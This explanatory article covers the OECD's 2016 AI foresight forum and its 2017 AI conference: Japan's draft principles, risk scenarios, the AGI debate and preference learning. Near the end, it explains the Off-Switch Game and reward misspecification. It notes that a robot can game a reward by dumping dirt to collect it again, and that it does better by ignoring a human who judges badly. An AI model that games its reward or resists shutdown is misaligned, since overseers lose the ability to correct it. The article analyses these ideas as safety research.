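# The OECD Conference "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" and the 2016 Forum That Preceded It

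## Why the OECD took up artificial intelligence in 2016

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris where 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies, compare policies and agree on common standards. Its current work on artificial intelligence (AI) began with two meetings. On 17 November 2016, it held a half-day Technology Foresight Forum on the economic and social implications of AI for the government delegates on its digital policy committee. On 26 and 27 October 2017, it held a two-day public conference called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". Only the 2017 meeting had that title, though people often treat the two as a single "2016 conference".

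*OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for a network of parliamentarians by two OECD officials, Perset and Nishigata (2018), lists the 2016 forum and the conference as separate events. Eleven outside speakers presented at the forum, according to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), while the conference had more than 40, according to CSISAC (2017), the council that represents civil society groups in the OECD's digital work. The forum was still open to some of these groups. CSISAC's *OECD Meetings* (2016) lists people from two digital rights groups, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, among those who took part.

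Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy division, closed the 2016 forum with a plan for a "multi-stakeholder discussion" in September 2017. The October conference appears to be that discussion, held a month later than planned.

### A committee whose standards do not bind

The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), in which delegates from member governments steer the OECD's digital work, hosted the forum. The committee dates from 1982, took the CDEP name in 2014 and is now the Digital Policy Committee. It meets twice a year, in the same week as its working parties on subjects such as privacy and communications infrastructure. It produces analysis and proposes standards for the OECD's governing Council to adopt, but it cannot legislate.

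The effect of this work in member countries is hard to measure. The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), which covered 2009 to 2020, rated the committee's direct policy impact as moderate based on quantitative data. Policymakers interviewed for the evaluation viewed the impact more favourably and credited the committee with taking up new topics before most governments or other international organisations did.

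The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not legally binding. Governments that adhere to a Recommendation make a political commitment to its principles, and the other adherents expect them to do their best to carry it out. The OECD regularly cites its 1980 privacy guidelines as an example of how a Recommendation can work without legal force.

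Those guidelines took a long time. The OECD first turned its attention to privacy and cross-border data in 1969, ran a seminar in 1974 and a large symposium in 1977, and then brought together an expert group under Michael Kirby of Australia to do the drafting. The Council adopted the text on 23 September 1980. At the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) are eight short principles:

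- collection limitation
- data quality
- purpose specification
- use limitation
- security safeguards
- openness
- individual participation, meaning a person's right to see and challenge the data about them
- accountability

The guidelines also give governments a practical reason to comply. Under the current version, which the Council revised in 2013, a member country should not restrict flows of personal data to another country that substantially observes the guidelines. A government that neglects them therefore gives its trading partners grounds to restrict those flows. The Council also instructs the committee to monitor and report on what countries do, so a government that falls behind has to explain why to the others.

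Andrew Wyckoff, then the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT in April 2016 that the privacy guidelines were "really the basis for many countries' privacy laws". Every adherent that answered the OECD's questionnaire for a 2021 report had privacy legislation, which is consistent with his claim. But the survey covered only adherents that chose to respond, and countries had other reasons to legislate, including European Union law. The record does support the view that a non-binding text can last and can supply the vocabulary that later laws use. Experts who reviewed the eight principles for the 2013 revision saw no need to rethink them.

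People who asked the OECD for something similar on AI had this precedent in mind. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate who followed the OECD's work for CSISAC, praised the guidelines as a model in CSISAC's *AI Challenges Need to be Addressed* (2020), but noted that they had come more than a decade before the modern internet. He argued that governments would not have that much time with AI.

### The Foresight Forums

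The committee took up AI through its Technology Foresight Forum, a series the OECD had run since 2005 to help policymakers see what new technical developments would mean for the internet economy. ITAC, which represents the internet's technical community at the OECD, still described the forums as annual in 2012, and listed radio-frequency identification tags and the "participative web" among the early themes. By 2016 the forums took place every two years, and the committee's delegates chose the theme. Recent forums had covered cloud computing (2009), information technology and green growth (2010), big data (2012) and the Internet of things (2014).

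Choosing AI as the theme of the 2016 forum committed the delegates only to half a day of presentations. Kooperation International, a German portal on research cooperation, had announced the 2014 forum as a half-day event where companies would present developments, held back-to-back with the committee's regular meeting. The 2016 forum followed the same format and was held alongside the committee's 73rd session.

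### Why AI, and why then

On its background page for the forum, the OECD gave AlphaGo's victory at Go as a reason for choosing AI. In March 2016 the program, made by Google's DeepMind, had beaten one of the world's best players, which experts had thought was at least ten years away. The OECD also wrote that AI already underpinned over half of global financial transactions, and that the consultancy Accenture expected it to raise labour productivity by 11% to 37% by 2035, depending on the country.

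Wyckoff was less enthusiastic in the April interview. He called the Go result "very notable" but saw "a little bit of hype at the moment" and said AI would take longer than people thought. When the interviewer asked what the OECD planned next, his colleague Alistair Nolan described a conference in Sweden and a book on the "next production revolution", a broad programme that ran from 3D printing to biotechnology. Neither official mentioned a forum on AI. In the spring of 2016, then, the people who ran this work saw AI as one technology among several.

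Other institutions also took up AI in 2016. In May the US National Science and Technology Council chartered a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which wrote *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The White House released that report in October and published the promised follow-up on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December, a month after the forum. In Britain the House of Commons science and technology committee published a report on robotics and AI. In late September Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to develop good practice. Four of those companies sent speakers to the Paris forum seven weeks later.

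Wyckoff cited the White House and the Partnership in the forum's welcoming remarks. They probably explain attendees' interest better than the choice of theme, since the White House report and the Partnership both appeared in the two months before the event. The OECD itself singled out Japan's role. According to its background page, member countries chose AI "with strong support from" Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), and Wyckoff thanked the ministry for encouraging the OECD to look at AI policy.

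The ministry was interested in AI before the AlphaGo match, which gave it a timely example for a case it was already preparing. According to a chronology from Chuo University (2017), the ministry's first study group on the social effects of increasingly intelligent information technology began in February 2015 and reported that June. A second group, on networks of AI systems, began work in February 2016 and issued an interim report on 15 April, two weeks before Japan was due to host a ministerial meeting of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies.

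### Japan's proposal at Takamatsu

The G7's ministers for information and communication technology (ICT) met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016, their first such meeting in about 20 years. Wyckoff attended as an observer for the OECD.

Japanese officials had briefed the press beforehand. The Japan Times (2016) reported on 15 April that the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, would propose principles for AI research and call for deeper discussion involving bodies such as the OECD. The government would also present an estimate that AI could be worth around ¥121 trillion to Japan by 2045. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) mentioned predictions that AI would surpass the human brain by 2045, and growing calls for ways to stop AI programs from running out of control and harming people. It also stated that developers "will have to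 comply" with the planned rules.

What Takaichi put on the table was softer. The ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, a one-page handout, asked the G7 to begin discussing an international guideline that developers would take into account. The handout referred to the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as a reference point. The ministry was thinking about AI systems that work over networks, often with one another, and it proposed eight principles for the people who research and build them:

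1. **Transparency:** people can explain and verify how the system behaves.
2. **User assistance:** the system helps its users and gives them suitable opportunities to make choices.
3. **Controllability:** humans can control the system.
4. **Security:** the system is robust and dependable.
5. **Safety:** the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
6. **Privacy:** the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
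7. **Ethics:** research and development respects human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. **Accountability:** researchers and developers answer to users and other stakeholders.

The OECD's summary of the forum describes these principles as "modelled on the OECD privacy guidelines". The resemblance is mostly in form, since both sets consist of eight brief principles without legal force. Both include security and accountability, and openness in the older set resembles transparency in the newer one. But the privacy guidelines place duties on whoever controls the data when an organisation collects and uses it, while Japan's draft addressed the earlier stage of development in the laboratory. The privacy guidelines have no counterpart to controllability because people in 1980 were not worried about databases acting on their own.

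Accounts differ on how the other ministers responded to this. Susumu Hirano, a Chuo University professor who presented the ministry's work at the OECD forum, recalled that the participating countries had agreed with Takaichi's proposal to convene stakeholders and formulate principles. The documents from Takamatsu record less agreement than that. In the ministry's *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), most items begin "we agreed", but the one on AI begins "Japan proposed". The joint declaration of the G7 ministers (2016) mentioned AI once, in a list with 5G, robotics and other emerging technologies, and promised to consider the wider social and economic implications of such technologies while staying "technology neutral". It did not adopt any of the eight principles as a principle for AI. The Japan Times (2016) reported that Takaichi herself claimed that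 day only to have been "generally supported" in calling for further discussion.

*G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), the ministry's transcript of the closing session, suggests that Japan was well ahead of the others on AI. None of the seven other heads of delegation who made opening comments mentioned it. They talked about connecting 1.5 billion more people to the internet and about the free flow of data. The British minister, Ed Vaizey, praised Japan's "very sensible approach" and offered to help refine the principles, but only when a reporter asked. Takaichi told reporters that the G7 should work with the OECD and other international organisations to assess AI's effects and develop principles for it.

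Japan left Takamatsu with goodwill but no agreed text, and the OECD was a natural next place to take the idea. The ministry kept working on the draft. By July 2017 it had nine principles, which it published for international discussion in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). Takamatsu's reputation grew afterwards. On the eve of the 2017 conference, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Frantz (2017), said in *Artificial intelligence* that Japan had drawn attention there to the need for high-level principles. A later joint statement, quoted in a presentation by Tsuchiya (2018), said the meeting had "initiated" the debate.

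### What the OECD meant by AI

The OECD's background page began its explanation of AI with a definition from Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who described it roughly as getting machines to do what would take intelligence if a person did it. The page attributed recent progress to more computing power, better system design and advances in machine learning, in which a program works out the rules for a task from examples instead of having programmers write them. Its examples were Google's translation service, which learned from translated documents online, and Facebook's face recognition, which learned from the company's database of known users.

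The OECD then divided AI into two kinds. "Applied AI" meant systems built for one specific problem or reasoning task, and it accounted for most research and most applications in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a machine capable of general intelligent action, as humans are. The OECD called AGI hypothetical, placed it in "a more distant future" and associated some of its problems with science fiction. It announced that the forum would focus on applied AI.

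Leaving out AGI was reasonable for a half-day meeting in 2016, since delegates had driverless cars and automated decisions to deal with and AGI did not exist. But it excluded part of what had motivated the forum's main sponsor. At Takamatsu, Takaichi had twice told reporters that people expected AI to match human intelligence some day, and if the press briefings are a guide, controllability was on Japan's list partly for that reason. The division between narrow AI and AGI also did not account for systems like the large language models that came later, which are trained for no particular task and then used for thousands. Several participants at the forum raised AGI anyway, saying that policymakers could not ignore the possibility of it.

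## The Technology Foresight Forum of November 2016

Hirano (2016), in *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*, his report to the Japanese communications ministry, noted that people had to stand at the forum, although such sessions normally had plenty of empty seats. The organisers asked him to keep his talk to about nine minutes and forty seconds. Eleven outside speakers shared half a day, so the others cannot have had much longer.

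The fullest record of the forum is the OECD's summary, which the speakers reviewed before it was published in February 2017. It covers each talk in a few paragraphs at most and attributes much of the discussion to unnamed "participants", so it shows what people claimed better than how they argued.

### Who spoke

Jörgen Abild Andersen, the committee's chair, moderated. After Wyckoff's welcome, the first panel covered the technology. Yves Demazeau, a research director at the French national research centre CNRS, opened with a survey of the field. He thought the media had fixated on machine learning, and he urged governments to fund every branch of AI, not only deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. He also thought France and the EU were lagging. Olivier Ezratty, a consultant, said that most applications in use automatically detected patterns in speech, images, video or user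 behaviour.

Speakers from three companies followed. Jonathan Sage of IBM preferred the phrase "augmented intelligence", because IBM presented its Watson system as an aid to doctors and other experts, who would still make the judgements. Ophélie Gerullis of Facebook described work on language, vision and planning, and conceded that machines still struggled with strategy and with images that depend heavily on context. Lynette Webb of Google said that Google Translate now used machine learning for eight language pairs and got much better results by translating whole sentences instead of words.

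Yuko Harayama then spoke by video link from Tokyo. She sat on the Japanese government's science and innovation council, which the prime minister chairs (Harayama, 2016). An advisory board under the council had been studying AI and society since May. The issues she listed included dependence on AI and "off switches" for people who would rather not use it.

The last panel discussed policy. Its speakers were Hirano and Tatsuya Kurosaka, who presented the Japanese ministry's studies; Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath; Cyrus Hodes of The Future Society, a group then based at Harvard's Kennedy School; and Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft. Kutterer wanted governments to modernise the law on data access, copyright and liability. She also wanted privacy practices to evolve so that companies could innovate and reuse data, which suited Microsoft's interests as a large seller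 of cloud computing.

Four of the eleven speakers worked for large American technology companies and three came from Japan. No trade union or consumer group gave a talk.

### The Japanese forecasts

Most of this was foresight only in a loose sense, because experts described the present and named their worries. The Japanese speakers were more systematic and set out stages, dates and classes of risk.

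Hirano explained how the ministry expected "AI networking" to develop. The study group's interim report, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published as *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), sets out four stages:

1. AI systems help people one at a time, without coordinating with one another. Examples are searching case law for a law firm or screening insurance applications.
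2. AI systems form networks and adjust to each other automatically. A driverless car, for instance, gets data on the road surface from roadside sensors and passes it to the cars behind.
3. AI extends people's physical and mental abilities. Machines decode information from the brain, and people operate robots by thought.
4. People and AI networks coexist. AI surrounds people like air, and serves them as a capable butler or even as a friend.

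The OECD's summary describes the first stage as AI working "independently from the Internet", but in the Japanese text these systems may well work through the internet and lack only links to other AI systems. The error matters a little because it makes the first stage look like the past, when it was a fair description of AI in 2016.

Hirano then applied the ministry's eight draft principles to a hypothetical "bridge case", in which a driverless car must either minimise casualties or protect its own occupants. In his report, he singles out transparency as the principle he used. Under that principle, a manufacturer could not hide the car's choice in its software, so regulators and buyers would know whom the car would protect. None of the eight principles settles whom it should protect, so regulators and buyers would still have to decide that.

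Kurosaka presented forecasts for the 2020s to the 2040s in public services, daily life and industry. Some of the dates below come from his slides, which Hirano attached to his report, and others from the ministry's interim report.

| Field | Forecast | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Household help | Sensors and robots assist with chores to suit each person's routine | By about 2018 |
| Disaster prevention | Real-time prediction of a disaster's effects guides evacuation | By about 2020 |
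| Manufacturing | Factories and supply chains adjust output to demand | Around 2020 |
| Public infrastructure | Operators collect and analyse supply and demand data in real time | By about 2025 |
| Retail | Robots restock convenience stores | Mid-2020s |
| Manufacturing | Automation begins at the design stage | Second half of the 2020s |
| Personal assistance | AI holds a natural conversation with people | Around 2030 |
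| Finance | Automated trading, loan screening and credit management become widespread | Around 2030 |
| Medicine | Automatic analysis of research papers speeds up drug development | 2030s |

The study group had compiled these dates from government white papers, consultancies' reports and its own members' estimates, and it knew they went out of date quickly. It noted in its report that in September 2014 forecasters had expected self-driving to arrive around 2020, yet by December 2015 the technology was already one step away. The estimate that AI could add ¥121 trillion to Japan's output by 2045 was based on similarly weak evidence. It was the average of interview answers from a handful of experts in each industry, which ranged from ¥44 trillion to ¥188 trillion.

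The predicted dates have a mixed record. Natural conversation came years early, with ChatGPT in November 2022, and automatic analysis of research papers, forecast for the 2030s, also came early. The forecast on household help is so vague that a robot vacuum cleaner on a timer might meet it. The lending forecast is not yet due, and nobody specified how much automated screening would count as "widespread".

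### What could go wrong

Kurosaka's treatment of risk has aged better. The OECD's summary reports five classes:

- AI networks that do not function properly
- accidents, criminal attacks and attacks by autonomous weapons
- invasion of privacy, as when a system infers people's intentions, health or future actions
- harm to human dignity and autonomy, for example through invisible manipulation of people's decisions
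- harm to democracy, when decision-making becomes opaque and nobody can tell who is responsible

His slides listed ten types of risk in two groups. Four concerned how systems function: security, faults in communications networks, opacity and loss of control. The other six concerned rights and interests, and covered accidents, crime, consumers, privacy, dignity and democracy. The OECD's summary makes the Japanese work seem tamer than it was. It combines the first group into one item that does not mention loss of control, and it omits his warning that a technological singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve itself at an accelerating pace, could bring down a human-centred system of values.

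The ministry's group had expected hacking, accidents and breaches of privacy from the first of its four stages, manipulation of people's minds in the third, and loss of control only in the fourth. It then tried writing concrete scenarios about robots, which it published in June 2016 in the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016). For each scenario, the group estimated the stage, the probability and the scale of damage, and proposed a response.

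Some of the scenarios involve everyday life at home. In one, an owner fails to update a robot dog, a virus infects it, and burglars use it to get into the house (high probability, medium damage). In another, a company goes bankrupt, its robot dogs stop singing, and the shock harms an elderly owner's health. In a more extreme scenario, abandoned "stray robots" band together and demand the right to vote. The group placed this scenario in the fourth stage, with a low probability and large damage.

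The exercise convinced the group that small, local losses of control could come early and needed attention soon. In the first stage, someone could hijack a robot's firmware, or a driver who had lost the habit of driving might be unable to take over when a partly automated car failed. Scenario work is meant to change minds in this way, and nothing else presented at the forum had produced a comparable revision. But the exercise's ratings were only "high", "medium", "low" or "uncertain", without numbers behind them, and most had no date, so nobody can now check how well calibrated they were.

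### Is artificial general intelligence a myth?

Participants at the forum disagreed most sharply about AGI, which the OECD had tried to keep off the agenda. Bryson called it a myth, several participants wanted policymakers to take it seriously, and others asked for realism about how long it would take.

Bryson defined intelligence as "doing the right thing at the right time". It requires detecting the context, learning which actions are available, and associating the two. She then appealed to combinatorics, the mathematics of how possibilities multiply. In a later essay for BBVA OpenMind, *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society*, she gives the example of an agent with 100 possible actions, which has 10,000 (100 × 100) possible two-step plans and ten billion five-step plans. People have far more than 100 possible actions, so no mind or machine can search through everything it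 might do.

The arithmetic is sound, and it rules out a machine that can solve every problem. But AGI in the OECD's sense only has to match human beings, and Bryson herself pointed out that combinatorics limits them too. If these limits do not prevent people from being generally intelligent, they cannot by themselves rule out a machine that is.

She explained that people cope by finding solutions and passing them on through language, so each generation starts from what earlier ones discovered. Machine learning, in her account, mines these accumulated solutions. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, she therefore predicted that the strategy would "soon plateau" once machines and people shared the same boundary of existing knowledge, though that boundary would keep expanding.

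Bryson's forecast has not held in mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems had proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which the systems could not have done by retrieving answers people already had. Her own theory helps to explain this, since she wrote that many processors searching at once can be effective if they can divide up the problem and recognise a solution. Solutions are unusually easy to recognise in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. Her forecast may hold up better in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

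Bryson's other ground was that AI is an artefact. People build a system's architecture, which limits it to knowledge and actions that make sense for its application. Her example is a chess program, which has no information beyond the board and the clock and cannot fire a gun. This described most software in 2016 well, but it fits large language models badly, because their developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method without choosing each ability that results. One model can now hold a conversation, write software and work through a long task with little supervision. At a later OECD session on the future of AI, Stuart Russell of Berkeley warned against deploying machines worldwide when people do not understand their internal operations and cannot predict their capabilities, according to the OECD's *WIPS AI Foresight Session Summary* (2023). If Russell is right, people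 can design a system without knowing its limits.

Part of Bryson's point still holds, because developers and operators decide whether to connect a model to a bank account, a laboratory or a weapon, and they are responsible for that decision.

She also argued in the essay that even very powerful AI would be unlikely to resemble a human being, because it would not share the motives that evolution gave to apes. That may well be true, but the argument is about motives, and a system with no ambition could still match people across most kinds of work.

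The OECD recorded neither the names nor the reasons of those who said that AGI could not be ignored. Their position needed much less proof than Bryson's, because they only had to show that AGI was possible and would matter enough to justify some preparation. The Japanese ministry's first study group, which finished before the group behind the forecasts began, had reached a similar view in its 2015 report. Most of its members doubted that any AI would match people by 2045 if the comparison included having a body and living in society, but they thought that AI could surpass people in the longer run.

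Four researchers argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived by reasonable standards (Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objected that this claim depends on functionalism, a theory that judges a mind by what it does. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, argued that people now mean such different things by the term that it only causes confusion. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, had already called the concept highly contested and a poor goal for research.

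The argument over the word can continue indefinitely. But the delegates in 2016 faced the practical question of whether to plan for systems with broad abilities, and the participants who refused to drop the subject were right.

In *Living with AGI*, Bryson (2018) observed that colleagues who imagined a future AGI taking power from humanity often ended up describing existing problems of law and government with technology added. She wanted people to deal with those problems at once instead of spending twenty years preparing for them. That observation is a better reason for caution than the claim that AGI was a myth, and people who expect AGI can still accept her advice.

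### Transparency and its price

Transparency was among the strongest themes of the day. Participants wanted people to be able to find out what an AI system had inferred about them, and to challenge the inference and any decision that followed. They thought transparency mattered most for systems that make decisions about people or run critical infrastructure.

Some participants preferred "explainability" or "understandability" to "transparency", arguing that code generated by AI quickly becomes too complex for people to decode. Seeing a system's workings does not guarantee understanding them. If a bank refused someone a loan, for example, full transparency might mean giving the applicant millions of numerical settings, while an explanation would be that their income was too low.

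Kurosaka proposed "reasonable transparency" as a compromise, described in his slides as a framework in which users and experts would work together to clarify how a system behaves in ordinary and extraordinary conditions. He realistically accepted that AI is unpredictable and that most users will never inspect an algorithm. But the framework did not specify who decides what is reasonable, and a company would probably accept less transparency than a rejected applicant would. In its interim report, the ministry proposed something more concrete, that developers should look at ways to record what a system does so that people can check afterwards.

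Webb said that Google's models currently faced a trade-off between accuracy and understandability, and that reducing it was a research problem. If she was right, a rule requiring explanations could force a hospital to use a less accurate diagnostic system. The loss of accuracy might be acceptable for a loan decision, where the applicant needs grounds for an appeal, but not for a scan, where the patient mostly wants the right answer. The forum did not sort cases in this way.

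### Robots as legal persons

Bryson argued against making robots legal persons because companies could then use them to escape legal and financial liability and to avoid tax. This argument was her most persuasive contribution, and it does not depend on any view about how intelligent machines might become.

She explained the mechanism in the BBVA OpenMind essay, in response to a 2016 proposal in the European Parliament to tax robots as "e-persons". A company automates part of its business, then splits that part off as a separate legal person that is liable for the damages and the tax, much like a shell company. Taxing the new person fairly would also be hard, because there is no equivalent of horsepower for measuring how many workers an algorithm replaces.

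Companies are already legal persons without being human, but Bryson answered that this makes sense only because people work in them, and that it would break down for an entity with no people in it. A legislature could also grant a robot personhood and keep its owner liable for everything it did, but then it is hard to see what the personhood would add.

At the forum she recommended the *Principles of Robotics* from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which treat robots as ordinary products. Under the principles, robots should be safe and lawful, should not be designed as weapons, and should not exploit vulnerable users by seeming human. Each robot should have a clear legal owner. The summary reports that participants generally shared this emphasis and records no dissent.

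### Who gains, and what to forbid

Several people feared that AI would be a "winner-takes-all" technology. The few companies and governments with enough data and money could control it and collect most of the benefits, while workers in developing countries bore much of the loss. Hodes said a global race to acquire AI had already begun and that it rewarded whoever moved first.

Webb responded that Google gave away TensorFlow, its machine learning software. This helped universities and small firms. But the OECD had attributed the danger to "large amounts of data and funding" on its background page, and TensorFlow provided neither. Google also sold access to models it had trained through its cloud business.

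Hodes and Bryson concluded that governments would have to redistribute income, but for different reasons. Hodes thought that AI might cause great unemployment and that countries might need to consider a universal income, a regular payment to everyone. The Japanese study group had also discussed this idea and found arguments for and against it. Bryson doubted that AI would cause such unemployment. She thought that AI made workers more alike, which let employers hire less skilled people and would worsen inequality even if everyone had work.

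She added a point about tax that the others missed. People who use online services give companies data and attention, and nobody puts a price on the exchange. The company may pay tax in at most one country, while its users live around the world. In her later essay she suggested taxing a company's market value instead of its income, and sharing the proceeds among countries according to the data each supplies. She acknowledged that no world government exists to collect such a tax, but her proposal was still more specific than Hodes's call for a "global dialogue".

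Some participants wanted to ban certain uses of AI, and autonomous weapons were their main example. Hodes asked governments to bring defence companies together to discuss the ethics of killer robots and drones. Webb listed whether AI should be kept out of some areas as an open question. Others proposed the milder measures of human intervention in dangerous situations and special safeguards for AI that simulates emotions. A digital economy committee with non-binding standards was a poor place to seek a weapons ban, but it could consider the milder measures.

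### The next steps

In closing, Carblanc said there was a consensus on the need for "human-centric AI", a phrase loose enough for IBM, Bryson and the Japanese government all to accept. Hirano told the ministry that participants had broadly favoured Japan's eight principles and were most interested in transparency, ethics and controllability. He was not a neutral judge, since he had just presented those principles. The OECD's summary records only that participants encouraged the organisation to develop general guidelines.

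The two accounts also differ on what Carblanc promised. In the OECD's version, the organisation would carry out analysis in 2017 and hold a multi-stakeholder discussion that September. If its members agreed, the committee could then consider guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018, drawing on work in Japan, the United States and Britain and on private initiatives such as the Partnership on AI. In Hirano's version, the OECD and Japan would jointly host a symposium in September or October 2017, based on Japan's proposal. The committee would discuss the matter that November and, if countries responded well, start working towards a Recommendation in 2018. The October conference fell within the dates Hirano gave. The Recommendation took longer, and in October 2018 Perset and Nishigata still listed it with a question mark.

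## The conference of October 2017

More than 40 speakers from government, business, universities and civil society discussed AI research, jobs, education, liability and competition at the 2017 conference. The conference was part of Going Digital, a two-year OECD project on digital change. Frantz had announced that it was meant to inform the OECD's later work and to begin engaging broadly with people outside the organisation.

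The OECD (2018) published the official summary in August 2018 as the 33-page Digital Economy Paper No. 270. According to its abstract, speakers broadly agreed that AI's rapid development called for national and international policy frameworks. They wanted governments to encourage adoption and set safeguards, and they worried most about opaque systems, algorithmic discrimination and privacy abuses. The participants' own accounts show more clearly where they disagreed.

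### Kasparov's opening

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, gave the opening remarks. In a piece for the conference, he called himself perhaps the first knowledge worker whose job a machine had threatened. He beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. He wrote that the defeat made him an optimist, because people had built the machine and would benefit from what they had learned. He expected people and machines to work together rather than compete. Machines would take over routine tasks, he argued, so people had to keep inventing tasks that were not routine. He added that trying to slow things down would only make it easier for machines to surpass people.

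Chess is a mixed precedent for this. Engines now play so well that a human partner adds little, but professional players still have careers because audiences want to watch people. Few other workers have that protection. Someone who needs a tax return, for example, does not mind whether a person or a machine prepares it. Kasparov also wrote that a machine could never find new directions for AI to explore, but he gave no reason.

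The sessions that followed were more practical. In *Why intelligent machines also need smart policies*, Zahn, a former OECD consultant, wrote that governments from Asia and the Nordic and Baltic countries presented visions of AI in society, while companies described systems that still struggled to understand human input or make sense of a road. Glance (2017) reported in *What should governments be doing about the rise of artificial intelligence?* that discussion of the technology centred on deep learning and that many participants thought data was the area most in need of regulation. Glance gave the example of software that helps American courts set sentences. A legal challenge to its use had failed because the courts found its outputs transparent enough. Judges were thus already deciding how much transparency was reasonable, a question the 2016 forum had left open.

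### A machine that is unsure what people want

The most technical proposal at the conference was to change how designers give AI its goals. They usually build a system to optimise a fixed objective. Zahn reports the suggestion that AI should instead learn people's preferences, through a technique called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and then work towards results that fit them.

The technique comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which starts from the difficulty of stating an objective correctly. If designers reward a cleaning robot for each bit of dirt it picks up, for example, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again. Giving the robot the goals it observes in people does not work either. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should help that person get coffee, but it should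 not seek coffee for itself.

Their solution is a game between a human and a robot:

1. Chance determines the state of the world and the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences. The robot knows only how likely each possible set of preferences is.
2. Both players see the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Both get the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences.
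4. Each sees what the other did. The robot updates its estimate of the preferences, and the next round begins.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human does better by teaching and the robot by learning, so nobody has to program either behavior as a separate goal.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to every value of θ, and the true value is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

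| | Human acts as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes | 2 staples | 1 paperclip and 1 staple |
| Value of the human's items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Robot's average estimate of θ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Robot makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Value of the robot's items | 45.90 | 50.00 |
| Total | 46.92 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.10 later. This works only if the robot expects to be taught. In older inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes that the person is just doing the task as well as possible, so it would misread a lesson as a preference. Zahn's description of AI learning by "observing human reactions" is closer to that older method and leaves out the human's part in the teaching.

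With the same numbers, if the robot knows nothing about θ, its best choice is 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever the human prefers. If it could ask for the exact value of θ before choosing, it would get about 67.8 on average. The robot should therefore ask unless asking itself loses more than 17.8 in value.

Deferring to a person follows a similar logic. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a human decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 − 4), and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because a human who knows the plan's value will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Russell, one of the technique's inventors, explained in his slides that the human will switch the robot off only if that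 leads to a better outcome, so the robot has an interest in allowing it.

Much of the argument depends on that "only if". If the human in this example judges wrongly in more than 40% of cases, the robot does better by ignoring them. A robot that is already certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, even if its certainty is misplaced. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a robot must explicitly model its uncertainty about what humans with limited rationality want if it is to remain under their supervision, though this may not be enough.

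Developers have since taken up preference learning, mostly in a different form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which they then use to train the chatbot. The objective comes from people, but the chatbot still optimises it as if it were correct. *AssistanceZero* (2025) is closer to the original idea because it treats the human as a second player in the same environment. On a single benchmark, its assistants did better than those trained by other methods, both in simulation and with real people.

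The larger gap for the policymakers in Paris was that the game has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing objectives only as a possible extension. Governments deal with such groups all the time, and even a machine that learned everyone's preferences perfectly would need a rule for deciding whose should prevail.

### Will there be work?

Mark Keese, who headed the OECD's division for skills and employability, moderated the session on jobs. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the labour market*, Keese said the immediate concern was whether people were "inventing ourselves out of work".

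Stuart Elliott of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine compared AI with adults using the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy and numeracy. He worked with a group of AI experts to estimate which of the survey's questions existing technology could answer, then compared that level with adults' scores. Only 11% of adults scored above the level that AI was close to reproducing. Elliott said that many people also failed at the things AI still could not do.

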